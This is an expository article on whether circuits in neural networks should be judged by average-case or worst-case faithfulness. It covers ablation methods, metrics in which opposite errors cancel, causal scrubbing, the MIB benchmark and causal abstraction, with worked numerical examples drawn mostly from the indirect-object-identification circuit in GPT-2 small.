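# Worst-case and average-case faithfulness as standards for circuit claims

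## What does it mean to say that a circuit implements a behaviour?

Average-case and worst-case faithfulness are two standards for judging the claim that a circuit, a small part of a trained neural network, carries out a particular behaviour of the whole network. The average-case standard requires the circuit's output to be close to the full network's output on average, over a set of inputs that call for the behaviour. The worst-case standard requires it to be close on every input in a stated set. A circuit can easily pass the average-case test and badly fail the worst-case test, so a reader who learns only that a circuit is "faithful" can't tell how close its output will be to the network's on any given input.

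The claim that a circuit implements a behaviour comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does through its internal computations. The field's aims lean towards the worst-case standard. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) says that people understand a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "(even on arbitrary inputs)" or to reach some other practical goal. The usual test is less demanding. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), researchers define a capability by a dataset of queries that exercise it and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the full model's performance on that dataset.

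### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network used in current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. To turn logits into probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit is 3.56 higher than another's, that token is about 35 times as probable.

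Between the input and the logits, the network keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and its components add to that vector one after another. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, reads from those with high weight, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. Because every component only adds to the vector, a later component reads a sum with one term for the original token and one for each earlier component. Researchers can therefore treat each earlier component as separately connected to each later one, and change one connection without changing the others. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections.

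The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete the sentence with the indirect object, here "Mary". They generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. This defines a task distribution, which is a set of inputs with a probability of drawing each. Their main measure was the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. For the full model, this difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts and was positive for 99.3 per cent of them.

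Their circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes, three of which are central. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads carry that signal to the end of the prompt, where it reduces the attention that the name mover heads pay to "John". The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Of the other four classes, two help to produce the duplicate signal, one makes the right answer less likely, and one takes over from the name movers when an experimenter disables them. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running and did not include them in the analysis.

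### Testing a circuit by ablation

To see what a circuit does on its own, researchers ablate everything outside it. They choose values that do not depend on the prompt and substitute them for the activity of the outside components, so that only the circuit responds to the prompt.

Zero ablation sets the output of components outside the circuit to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. They suggested that this was because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) raises the same objection but uses zero ablation in its main experiments, then repeats them with mean ablation as a check.

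Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts from the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice and no single answer is right. Averaging removes information that varies across the reference set, such as which name is the answer, and keeps information that is constant, such as the fact that a name should come next.

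Resample ablation uses the activity that components outside the circuit had on one other input, called the patch input. The experimenter runs the full model on the patch input, say a sentence in which Gary and Nora go to the store and Naomi buys flowers, and stores every component's output. The experimenter then runs the model on the original prompt and, for each connection outside the circuit, subtracts the sending component's current output from what the receiving component reads and adds the stored output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that such an experiment can only reveal components that deal with the difference between the two inputs. If the patch input keeps both names but swaps their roles, the experiment will find the heads that track who the indirect object is but miss components that respond only to the general setting, which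 is the same in both inputs.

A claim that a circuit implements a behaviour is incomplete unless it names the ablation used to test it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was not in doubt. One of its connections carries useful information only about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation preserves this information, so the circuit can omit the connection, whereas zero ablation destroys it, so the connection has to stay in. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. In the IOI case, they recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the machinery for deciding that a name comes next, and mean ablation to those who take that decision as given.

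### The two readings

Comparing the circuit with the full model on an input x takes a number for how far apart their outputs are, the discrepancy d(x). One option is the gap between their logit differences. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes in the whole vocabulary. If M(v|x) and C(v|x) are the probabilities that the full model and the ablated model give to token v, then

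d(x) = Σ M(v|x) · log [ M(v|x) / C(v|x) ],

with the sum running over all tokens v. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is large when the circuit gives very little probability to a token that the full model thinks likely. Suppose the full model is practically certain of "Mary". A circuit that gives "Mary" 99 per cent has a divergence of about 0.01, and a circuit that gives her 0.7 per cent has a divergence of about 5.

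The sentence "the circuit implements the behaviour" can now mean either of two things:

- Average-case faithfulness: the expected value of d(x), for x drawn from the task distribution, is at most ε.
- Worst-case faithfulness: d(x) is at most δ for every x in a domain X.

Suppose a circuit's discrepancy is 0.01 on 999 of 1,000 equally likely prompts and 5 on the last. The mean is (999 × 0.01 + 5) / 1,000, or about 0.015, and the maximum is 5. With a tolerance of 0.1 for both ε and δ, the circuit passes the average-case test but fails the worst-case test, since its maximum is 50 times the tolerance. Complete failure on the last prompt raises the mean by only about 0.005, from the 0.01 it would have been if that prompt had behaved like the others.

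If the discrepancy is at most δ on every input in the domain, its mean is also at most δ, whatever the probabilities of those inputs. A small mean gives only a weak guarantee about single inputs. For a discrepancy that cannot be negative, such as the KL divergence, a mean of 0.015 over 1,000 equally likely prompts allows a value as high as 15 on one of them, but no higher.

Most definitions in the literature take the average-case form. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define a circuit's faithfulness as the expectation of a per-example comparison, and *GKnow* (2026), which looks for circuits behind gender predictions, describes faithfulness as a metric of "expected model behavior". It is easy to mistake average-case faithfulness for the stronger, worst-case kind. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*,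 call a circuit faithful if its accuracy over the task distribution falls at most ε below the full model's, and then infer that it is faithful to the same tolerance on "any particular prompt". That does not follow, because a circuit that loses a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy over 1,000 prompts may owe the whole loss to a single prompt that the full model gets right and the circuit gets wrong.

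The theorem that Chen and colleagues go on to prove does not need this inference, because it assumes a worst-case bound. They suppose that on every prompt, the full model's top logit exceeds the next by at least γ, and ablation changes each logit by at most δ, where δ is less than γ/2. Ablation can then shrink the gap by at most 2δ, which is less than γ, so the same logit remains highest and the circuit gives the full model's answer on every prompt.

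uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, put the case for looking at the worst inputs directly, and found that the IOI circuit departs far from the full model on some quite ordinary prompts.

### What "every input" ranges over

The average-case reading already specifies its inputs, since an expectation needs a distribution. In the worst-case reading, "every input" has no meaning until someone states the domain, and the choice of domain can determine whether a circuit counts as faithful. The domain cannot sensibly be every string of tokens, because most strings contain no indirect object to identify. It could be everything the 15 IOI templates can generate, or it could be every English sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, which is closer to what the task's name suggests.

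Wang and colleagues tested prompts that fall outside the original templates but are still English sentences. They added a sentence that mentions the indirect object a second time, as in "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John hands over the milk. The full model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, and the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that the original templates never produce. A worst-case claim about English sentences has to cover such prompts, even though one about the templates does not. Ablation experiments alone do not justify the wider claim. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that they make no claims about behaviour outside the prompt distributions they use.

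Under resample ablation, the circuit's output depends on the patch input x̃ as well as on the prompt x, so the discrepancy becomes d(x, x̃), and one can average or maximise over each variable. Suppose we pair each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 patch inputs, and the discrepancy is 0.01 on every pair except one, where it is 5. The mean over all million pairs is barely above 0.01. Averaging over patch inputs and then taking the worst prompt gives about 0.015. The maximum over all pairs is 5. Someone who reports that a circuit holds "on every prompt" may therefore have missed a large failure by averaging over patch inputs.

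A circuit claim also needs to specify a separate domain for the patch inputs. In the original IOI data, each prompt and its patch input have the same place and object and differ only in the names. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any prompt to be paired with any patch input from the same template, which raised the mean KL divergence for the IOI circuit from 0.59 to 5.15. They argue that changing the place or object should not matter, because the published explanation mentions neither. This seems right if the explanation is meant to cover the full model's whole output on these prompts. The argument is weaker if the explanation is meant to cover only the choice between the two names, because the full model may well use the object to adjust the probabilities of other words. Free mixing would then penalise the circuit for failing to reproduce an effect it was never claimed to explain.

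### Outputs, computations and correct answers

Both readings concern outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement of outputs behavioural faithfulness and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's. A lookup table of the full model's outputs on every prompt in the domain would have zero discrepancy but would not explain how the model computes them.

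A circuit is part of the network, unlike a lookup table, but it can still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing only one of them would match the model's outputs perfectly but leave out half the mechanism. They therefore added a completeness test, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still perform alike when the same heads are removed from both, for every possible set of heads. There are far too many sets to try them all. The IOI circuit looked complete on random sets, but a search for sets that would make the two differ found gaps of up to 3.09 in average logit difference, 87 per cent of the full model's score.

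Chen and colleagues found something similar using a different method. They extracted two subnetworks from GPT-2 that both solve the IOI task with 100 per cent accuracy but share only 96 of the 2,351 connections that appear in either. This shows that good task performance does not single out one mechanism. Accuracy is a looser criterion than agreement of whole output distributions, however, so the result leaves open whether two such different circuits could both pass a strict worst-case test.

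Agreement on a single input is weaker evidence still. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that the discrepancy on one sample can rise and fall as researchers add connections to a circuit, so a close match there may be luck. The theory of causal abstraction defines more exactly what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm internally, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses it for that purpose. This account still leaves a choice between averages and maxima. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition requires internal activations to match closely "over some data distribution", but doesn't specify whether they must match on average or on every input.

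Matching the model is also different from solving the task. Shi and colleagues use one function to score an output against the right answer and another to compare the circuit with the full model. If the comparison is the absolute gap between their scores, a circuit that scores higher than the model on a prompt is as unfaithful there as one that scores lower by the same amount. The accuracy criterion of Chen and colleagues penalises a circuit only when it does worse than the model. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on 0.7 per cent of IOI prompts, and a circuit that always picks the right name differs from the model on all of those prompts.

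Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured this by scoring agreement separately on prompts that the full model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, four IOI circuits chose the same name as the full model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it gets right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it gets wrong. The circuit from Wang and colleagues, one of the four, scored 99.5 and 15.2 per cent. If the full model gets 0.7 per cent of prompts wrong, that circuit would still agree with it on about 98.9 per cent of all prompts.

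## What does an average faithfulness score measure, and what can it hide?

A faithfulness score summarises in one number how closely a circuit matches the full model across thousands of prompts. The score depends on whether the researcher compares the two before or after averaging over prompts. If the researcher measures the size of the gap on each prompt and then averages, every gap adds to the total. If the researcher instead averages the circuit's and the model's results separately and then compares the averages, prompts on which the circuit overshoots can offset prompts on which it falls short. Because of this cancellation, a circuit can get a perfect score without matching the model on any prompt.

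### Scores in common use

Let m(M, x) be the full model's logit difference on prompt x, m(C, x) the circuit's, and E[ ] the average over the task distribution. Shi and colleagues take the gap on each prompt before averaging:

E[ |m(M, x) − m(C, x)|^k ], where k is 1 or 2.

Absolute values and squares are never negative, so gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. The same is true of the expected KL divergence. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports this divergence together with task accuracy. Unlike the divergence, accuracy gives no weight to words unrelated to the task.

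Wang and colleagues compared two averages for their IOI circuit. They divided the circuit's mean logit difference by the model's,

E[m(C, x)] / E[m(M, x)] × 100,

and got 87 per cent. Many later papers subtract a baseline m(∅), the logit difference that remains when the experimenter ablates every component. The normalised score is

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

which is 0 if the circuit does no better than the baseline and 1 if its logit difference equals the model's. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, made this ratio the basis of a benchmark for methods that find circuits. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, a study of models that take both images and text, computed the ratio for each prompt and then averaged.

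Comparing the circuit's task accuracy with the model's also means comparing two averages. One published circuit, which completes variable names in Python documentation, was right on 58 per cent of prompts, and the full model was right on 56 per cent. The same close figures would result if the circuit and the model were both right on only 14 per cent of prompts and exactly one of them was right on each of the others.

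To see how the scores differ, suppose the full model's logit difference is 3 on every prompt, so it prefers the right name by about 20 to 1. The circuit's logit difference is 5 on half the prompts (about 148 to 1) and 1 on the other half (less than 3 to 1).

| Score | Calculation | Result | Can opposite errors cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute gap | (2 + 2) / 2 | 2 | No |
| Mean squared gap | (4 + 4) / 2 | 4 | No |
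| Mean KL divergence, if only the two names have any probability | (0.05 + 0.17) / 2 | 0.11 | No |
| Ratio of averages | 3 / 3 | 100% | Yes |
| Average of ratios | (167% + 33%) / 2 | 100% | Yes |
| Normalised score f, with a baseline of 0 | (3 − 0) / (3 − 0) | 1 | Yes |
| Accuracy, circuit against model | 100% against 100% | No gap | Yes |

Errors can cancel out even when a ratio is computed on each prompt, since 167 and 33 per cent average to 100. To prevent this, a researcher would have to average each ratio's distance from 100 per cent, which is 67 percentage points on every prompt here.

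Averaging ratios can also distort the score, because a prompt on which the model's logit difference is close to zero can produce a very large ratio. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The ratio of averages is 4 / 4.1, or 98 per cent, but the separate ratios are 75 and 1,000 per cent, which average to 538 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scored substantially higher when they averaged percentages than when they divided averages. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, and scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many single prompts.

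Shi and colleagues call their equivalence test stringent, but it can still allow cancellation. It checks whether the circuit outperforms the model on 40% to 60% of inputs. All four of their circuits from trained transformers failed, including the IOI circuit. The circuit in the table would pass because it beats the model on exactly half of the prompts, but a circuit that fell short of the model by a negligible 0.001 on every prompt would fail.

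### Scores above 100 per cent

A circuit scores above 100 per cent when it favours an answer more strongly than the full model does. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied garden-path sentences, which at first suggest the wrong structure. The opening "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if "the bill" begins a new clause. Their circuits consisted of features, which are patterns of activity that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out. A 65-feature circuit for such sentences in Pythia-70m, a small language model, had a normalised score of 3.48, or 348 per cent. Their other three circuits scored 0.20, 0.07 and 0.23.

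A score of 3.48 means that, averaged over sentences, the circuit moved the logit difference about three and a half times as far from the baseline as the full model did. Hanna and Mueller think the circuit lacked many features that push the other way. The score moved towards 1, though not steadily, as they added features with weaker effects, which supports their explanation. The small dataset may also have raised the score. They averaged the ratio over 24 sentences of this type, so a single sentence with a ratio of 60 would have contributed 2.5 to the score.

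Anyone who assumes that a higher score is better would rank this circuit first of the four, although it is the furthest from its model. Overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others can also average out to a score that looks like success. A circuit that scored 3.48 on a quarter of prompts and 0.20 on the rest would average 1.02.

### Causal scrubbing

The scores above test whether a set of components is enough to reproduce a behaviour. Causal scrubbing also tests what those components represent. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed it in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) as a systematic way to check interpretations. The researcher writes the interpretation as a simple computation and states which part of the network carries out each step.

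Suppose a network takes three numbers and has to report whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. The procedure works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its correct answer, "true".
2. Under the hypothesis, D is true for this input. Draw another input for which D is true, say (8, 0, 4), to supply D's value.
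3. For (8, 0, 4), A is true and B is false. Draw a new input for each that agrees on this, say (4, 1, 9) for A and (7, 2, 5) for B. For C, draw any input at all.
4. Within A, keep the 4 but take the second and third numbers from a random input, since A should ignore them. Do the same for B, keeping the 2.
5. Run the network with all these replacements and compute its loss, a number that is higher the worse its answer, against the correct answer from step 1.
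6. Repeat many times and average.

If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should stay the same, because every replacement preserves what matters under the hypothesis. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* turns the result into a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model) × 100.

L_model is the average loss of the intact network, L_scrubbed is the average loss with the replacements, and L_random is the average loss with the correct answers shuffled among the inputs. Because the percentage compares averages, increases in loss on some inputs can cancel decreases on others. The percentage can also be negative or exceed 100.

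Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The basic hypothesis was that two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing ones, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The hypothesis recovered 88 per cent of the loss with an added claim about where the first two heads get their information, 84 per cent with a claim about the third head instead, and 72 per cent with both. More specific hypotheses permit more replacements, so they have more chances to fail. Under the same method, a simple account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed last time, recovered only 35 per cent, while a more complicated account recovered 86 per cent. It is hard to say how good 86 per cent is, and one of the researchers wrote a few months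 later that they were "pretty confused" about how to interpret these numbers.

### False hypotheses that pass

Experimenters have also tried causal scrubbing on synthetic graphs, which are small hand-built computations whose correct explanation is known. One graph adds four digits from left to right. They scored 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the digits could be added, with 10,000 resamples. The correct order gave a mean squared error of zero, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, because a + b equals b + a. Other swaps raised the loss, and the loss was higher when a hypothesis got more of the additions wrong.

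So the method can rank hypotheses sensibly, but it cannot distinguish between two ways of computing the same result. If a graph computes whether 1/a is less than 1/b for positive a and b, the hypothesis that it directly computes whether a is greater than b has zero loss. The two computations agree on every such input, so averaging does not cause this failure.

Cancellation is a more serious problem, because it lets through hypotheses that are wrong about the outputs. Suppose the task is to add up a list of numbers whose last entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network adds them correctly but then adds 2 too many, so its mean absolute error is 2. According to a false hypothesis, the network ignores the last entry. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces that entry with a random +1 or −1:

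- Half of the time, the new entry equals the old one, and the error stays at 2.
- A quarter of the time, −1 replaces +1, and the error falls to 0.
- A quarter of the time, +1 replaces −1, and the error rises to 4.

The mean error is still 2. Shuffled answers give an error of 6, so the loss recovered is (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100 per cent, even though the replacement changed the network's output by 2 on half the runs.

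The false hypothesis passes because the network makes errors that a replacement can correct by chance. If the network had added the numbers perfectly, every change would have increased the error. Squared error would also have exposed the false hypothesis, because the intact network would have a loss of 4 and the scrubbed network a loss of 6.

In a simpler example, a network is supposed to say whether two binary digits differ, but it just returns the first digit. Its mean error is 0.5, and testing the false hypothesis that it returns the second digit gives the same mean error. Because the network does no better than chance, the formula for loss recovered divides zero by zero, and the only evidence for the hypothesis is that the two losses are equal.

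A false hypothesis can even bring in information that the network doesn't have. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a model that has to guess the last binary digit of a hash it cannot compute. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model's best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and decline to answer in hard ones, which earns 0.25 points per round on average.

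To test the false hypothesis that the model computes the correct answer in hard rounds, causal scrubbing replaces each hard input with one that would produce the same answer if the hypothesis were true. Half of the time, the replacement is another hard input, and the model declines to answer. The other half, it is an easy input on which the model's guess happens to be the correct digit for the original. The average score in hard rounds rises from 0 to 5, and the overall average rises to about 2.6, ten times the real model's average. A surplus this large would look suspicious on its own, but a smaller one could offset the score lost when the explanation leaves out a real mechanism.

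### Proposed repairs

One fix is to compare the outputs of the scrubbed and intact networks on each input. In the list example, these differ by 1 on average, so the false hypothesis no longer looks perfect. A reader makes the same argument in a comment on the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, using a network that computes sin(x) and data on which the correct answer is always 0. Over a full cycle, an explanation that computes cos(x) has the same mean squared error as the network, 0.5, but the mean squared difference between their outputs is 1.

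According to a reply to that comment, comparing outputs would indeed let through fewer false explanations, but incomplete ones could still pass. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) in three separate parts, one of the positive parts alone matches every output, much like one of Wang and colleagues' two parallel sub-circuits. To match the outputs, an explanation must also reproduce any random noise in them, which is one argument against requiring agreement on every input.

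Another proposal is to keep the loss but choose the replacements differently. Causal scrubbing makes as many replacements as the hypothesis permits and draws them at random. An adversary could instead look for the permitted replacements that give the highest loss. In the list example, an adversary who always puts in +1 raises the mean error from 2 to 3 and exposes the mistake.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proposes a weaker adversary, who can forbid some replacements by adding detail to the hypothesis but cannot choose among those that remain. This would deal with the hash example, because distinguishing easy rounds from hard ones removes the surplus. It would not help in the list example, because whatever detail the adversary adds, random draws still put in +1 as often as −1 overall, so the increases and decreases in error still balance.

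Searching for the worst replacements gives a less smooth measure of how wrong a hypothesis is than averaging does. A hypothesis that fails on one rare replacement can have the same maximum loss as one that fails on nearly all of them. Researchers who improve an explanation step by step, as Redwood Research did with induction heads, would therefore often see no change in the score after a real improvement.

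### How the ablation changes a score

The errors described so far come from summarising outputs badly, but the choice of ablation can change the outputs themselves. In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then rescored the IOI circuit under several procedures. Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87 per cent after replacing the whole output of each head outside the circuit. That leaves every connection between heads in the circuit intact, including some that the published explanation doesn't mention. Miller and colleagues instead replaced individual connections, keeping only those in the explanation. This procedure best represents the published hypothesis, and it raised the median score to well over 100 per cent.

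Resample ablation also gave lower scores than mean ablation. For a circuit that identifies the sport a famous athlete plays, switching from mean to resample ablation reduced the score to zero. Ablating heads at every token position gave lower scores than ablating them only where the circuit doesn't use them. A larger reference set for mean ablation gave higher scores.

Summarising the outputs more strictly would not resolve these disagreements. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3 on every prompt, and the circuit's is always 3 under mean ablation and always 2 under resample ablation. For each ablation, every prompt gives the same result, so the average hides nothing, but the score is 100 per cent under mean ablation and 67 per cent under resample ablation.

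An ablation can even hide a component's role on every input. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical model that normally uses two modules, M1 and M2, but switches to a backup, M3, when M2 outputs zero. If M2's average output is zero, mean ablation activates M3. The model then performs almost as well as before, so M2 looks irrelevant. Under resample ablation, M2's output is not zero, so M3 stays inactive and performance drops. A worst-case test that used mean ablation could therefore miss M2's role, just as an average would.

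Researchers can separate the two sources of error by changing one thing at a time. With the ablation fixed, they can examine the spread of gaps across prompts, which the average hides. They can also change only the ablation, keeping the prompts and the formula fixed, so that any change in the score comes from the ablation.

### What benchmarks now use

MIB makes scores comparable by fixing the ablation. Each prompt is paired with a patch input, such as the same multiple-choice question with its answers reordered, and every circuit is tested on the same pairs. The scores still depend on the ablation chosen. Mueller and colleagues used one search method with different ablations to find IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, then tested all of them with the benchmark's patch inputs. Circuits found with patch inputs had an average distance of 0.03 from the model, compared with 0.29 for circuits found with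 mean ablation and 0.75 for random circuits. They expected the patch-input circuits to do better, partly because that search was more similar to the test.

The benchmark scores search methods by the circuits they find at a range of sizes. If C_k is the circuit that contains a proportion k of the model's connections, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

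The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds components that help with the task, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits are from the model, so 0 is best. CMD therefore counts overshooting as an error, but it takes the absolute value only after averaging over prompts. Overshooting at one circuit size can't cancel undershooting at another, but overshooting on one prompt can still cancel undershooting on another. For example, the circuit with logit differences of 5 and 1 has an f of 1, so it would add nothing to CMD.

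*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists CPR scores of up to 3.20 from a competition built on the benchmark. The 3.20 is for the IOI task in Gemma-2, where the same method also has a CMD of 0.04. The two scores must come from different circuits, because a curve with an average height of 3.20 is on average at least 2.20 away from 1. A method's good CMD is therefore no evidence that the circuits behind its CPR resemble the model.

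Later papers also use these scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for Llama 3.1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses both scores but notes that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding components that work against the right answer, since including them lowers f. Nikankin and colleagues call a circuit sufficient if it is the smallest whose average ratio exceeds 80 per cent. A circuit that scored 165 per cent on half of the prompts and zero on the rest would average 82.5 per cent and clear that threshold. The expected KL divergence that Chen, Yang and colleagues report would register both the overshoot and the zero, because divergences on different prompts cannot cancel out.

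## How does the theory of causal abstraction define an approximate match?

A simple model of a system is a causal abstraction of a more detailed one when it predicts what the detailed model does, even after someone changes one of the detailed model's internal variables. The faithfulness scores described so far compare outputs over a range of inputs. A test of causal abstraction also covers a range of internal changes, so a researcher can average over one range and take the maximum over the other.

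### Exact abstraction

A causal model consists of variables and equations, and each equation computes one variable from others. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and a context assigns a value to each of these variables. An intervention replaces an internal variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

Suppose a model adds three whole numbers in two steps, S = a + b and T = S + c. In the context a = 17, b = 25, c = 9, it computes S = 42 and T = 51. If an experimenter intervenes to set S to 60, T becomes 69.

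A simpler model of the same process keeps only last digits. We can get a simplified result from the context in two ways. We can run the detailed model and then simplify, which turns 42 and 51 into 2 and 1. Or we can simplify the context to 7, 5 and 9 and then run the simple model, where 7 + 5 ends in 2 and 2 + 9 ends in 1. The results also match under the intervention. The detailed model gives 69, which ends in 9, and the simple model, with S set to 0, gives 0 + 9 = 9. The last-digit model is an exact abstraction of the detailed one because the two methods give the same result for every context and every intervention.

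Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, write the condition as

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) for every context u and every allowed intervention i.

M_L is the detailed (low-level) model and M_H is the simple (high-level) one. The function τ maps detailed states to simple ones, τ_U does the same for contexts, and ω translates interventions. In the running example, the detailed model contains wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points of the equatorial Pacific, and the simple model has one variable for wind and one for temperature, with El Niño as one of its states. Setting the wind at only a few points would fix only part of the simple wind variable, so that intervention has no translation and the definition leaves it out.

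In a neural network, the context is the input, and an intervention replaces some internal activity, such as the output of an attention head, with chosen values. The simple model is the researcher's explanation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. They point out that the low-level causal facts about a network are already known, since anyone with access can read its weights, and that researchers can change its variables more precisely than anyone can change those of the weather or a brain. Researchers still have to find out which simpler models are true of the network.

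A circuit claim fits this scheme too. In the 2025 journal version, *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the simple model has an input, an output and a switch. With the switch off, the output is the full model's output. With the switch on, the experimenter has ablated all connections outside the circuit, and the output should be the claimed behaviour, which is defined only for the task's inputs. The abstraction is exact if the circuit produces the claimed behaviour on every one of those inputs. An exact circuit claim is therefore a worst-case claim with a tolerance of zero, and averages come in only when researchers relax it.

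### The maximum over contexts and interventions

Beckers and colleagues think that high-level models in science are generally only approximate, so they measure how far apart the results of the two routes are. The researcher chooses the metric, which gives the distance between two states of a model, and can give zero weight to variables that don't matter for their purpose. A metric has to be symmetric, which rules out the KL divergence but not the gap between two logit differences.

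They first compare two models that have the same variables but different equations:

d_max(M₁, M₂) = max over i and u of d(M₁(u, i), M₂(u, i)).

A full model and its ablated version are such a pair, because ablation changes how some components get their values but doesn't add or remove variables. Suppose the only allowed intervention is to change nothing, and only the output has any weight. Then d_max is the largest discrepancy on any input, and worst-case faithfulness requires it to be at most δ. Allowing more interventions makes the requirement stricter, since the two models must then also respond alike to the same change in an internal value.

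For a detailed and a simple model with different variables, the distance is

d_τ(M_L, M_H) = min over τ_U of [ max over i and u of d( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) ) ].

The distance is zero exactly when the simple model is an exact abstraction. Taking the minimum means that the simple model is judged under the most favourable matching of contexts. This matching matters for a network, although Beckers and colleagues consider it unimportant. Suppose a network answers "Mary" to one prompt and "John" to another, and a proposed algorithm gives the opposite answers. If the matching τ_U may swap the two prompts, the distance is zero, even though the algorithm is wrong about both. Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by having the researcher fix in advance which network input corresponds to which algorithm input.

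Researchers often explain a network by finding a circuit that approximates the full model and then describing the circuit with a simple algorithm. Beckers and colleagues prove that if the circuit is within α of the full model and the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the circuit, then the algorithm is within kα of the full model, where k is the largest factor by which simplifying magnifies the difference between circuit and model. This factor can be large. Suppose the full model's logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 0.01 on some prompt and the circuit's is −0.01. The gap is only 0.02, but if the algorithm outputs just a name, and two different names count as a distance of 1, simplifying magnifies the gap fifty times. A tight worst-case bound on the error in a circuit's logits therefore doesn't guarantee that an algorithm describing the circuit gives the full model's answers.

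### Averages and tail probabilities

Once contexts have probabilities, several distances become reasonable. Beckers and colleagues first replace the maximum over contexts with an expectation and keep the maximum over interventions:

max over i of Σ_u P(u) · d( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) ),

again with the best choice of τ_U, which must now also carry the probabilities of the detailed contexts over to the simple ones. This is a mixed measure: it gives the average error under the worst intervention. If the only intervention is to leave everything alone, it reduces to average-case faithfulness.

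Wang and colleagues' completeness test is nearly the same as the mixed measure. They searched for the worst set of heads to remove but averaged over prompts. Errors on different prompts could cancel in their test, though, which can't happen in the mixed measure.

Someone may also care about how often large errors occur and not mind small ones. For this purpose Beckers and colleagues define a distance based on the tail probability, the probability that the error is at least β:

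max over i of P( error in context u under intervention i ≥ β ).

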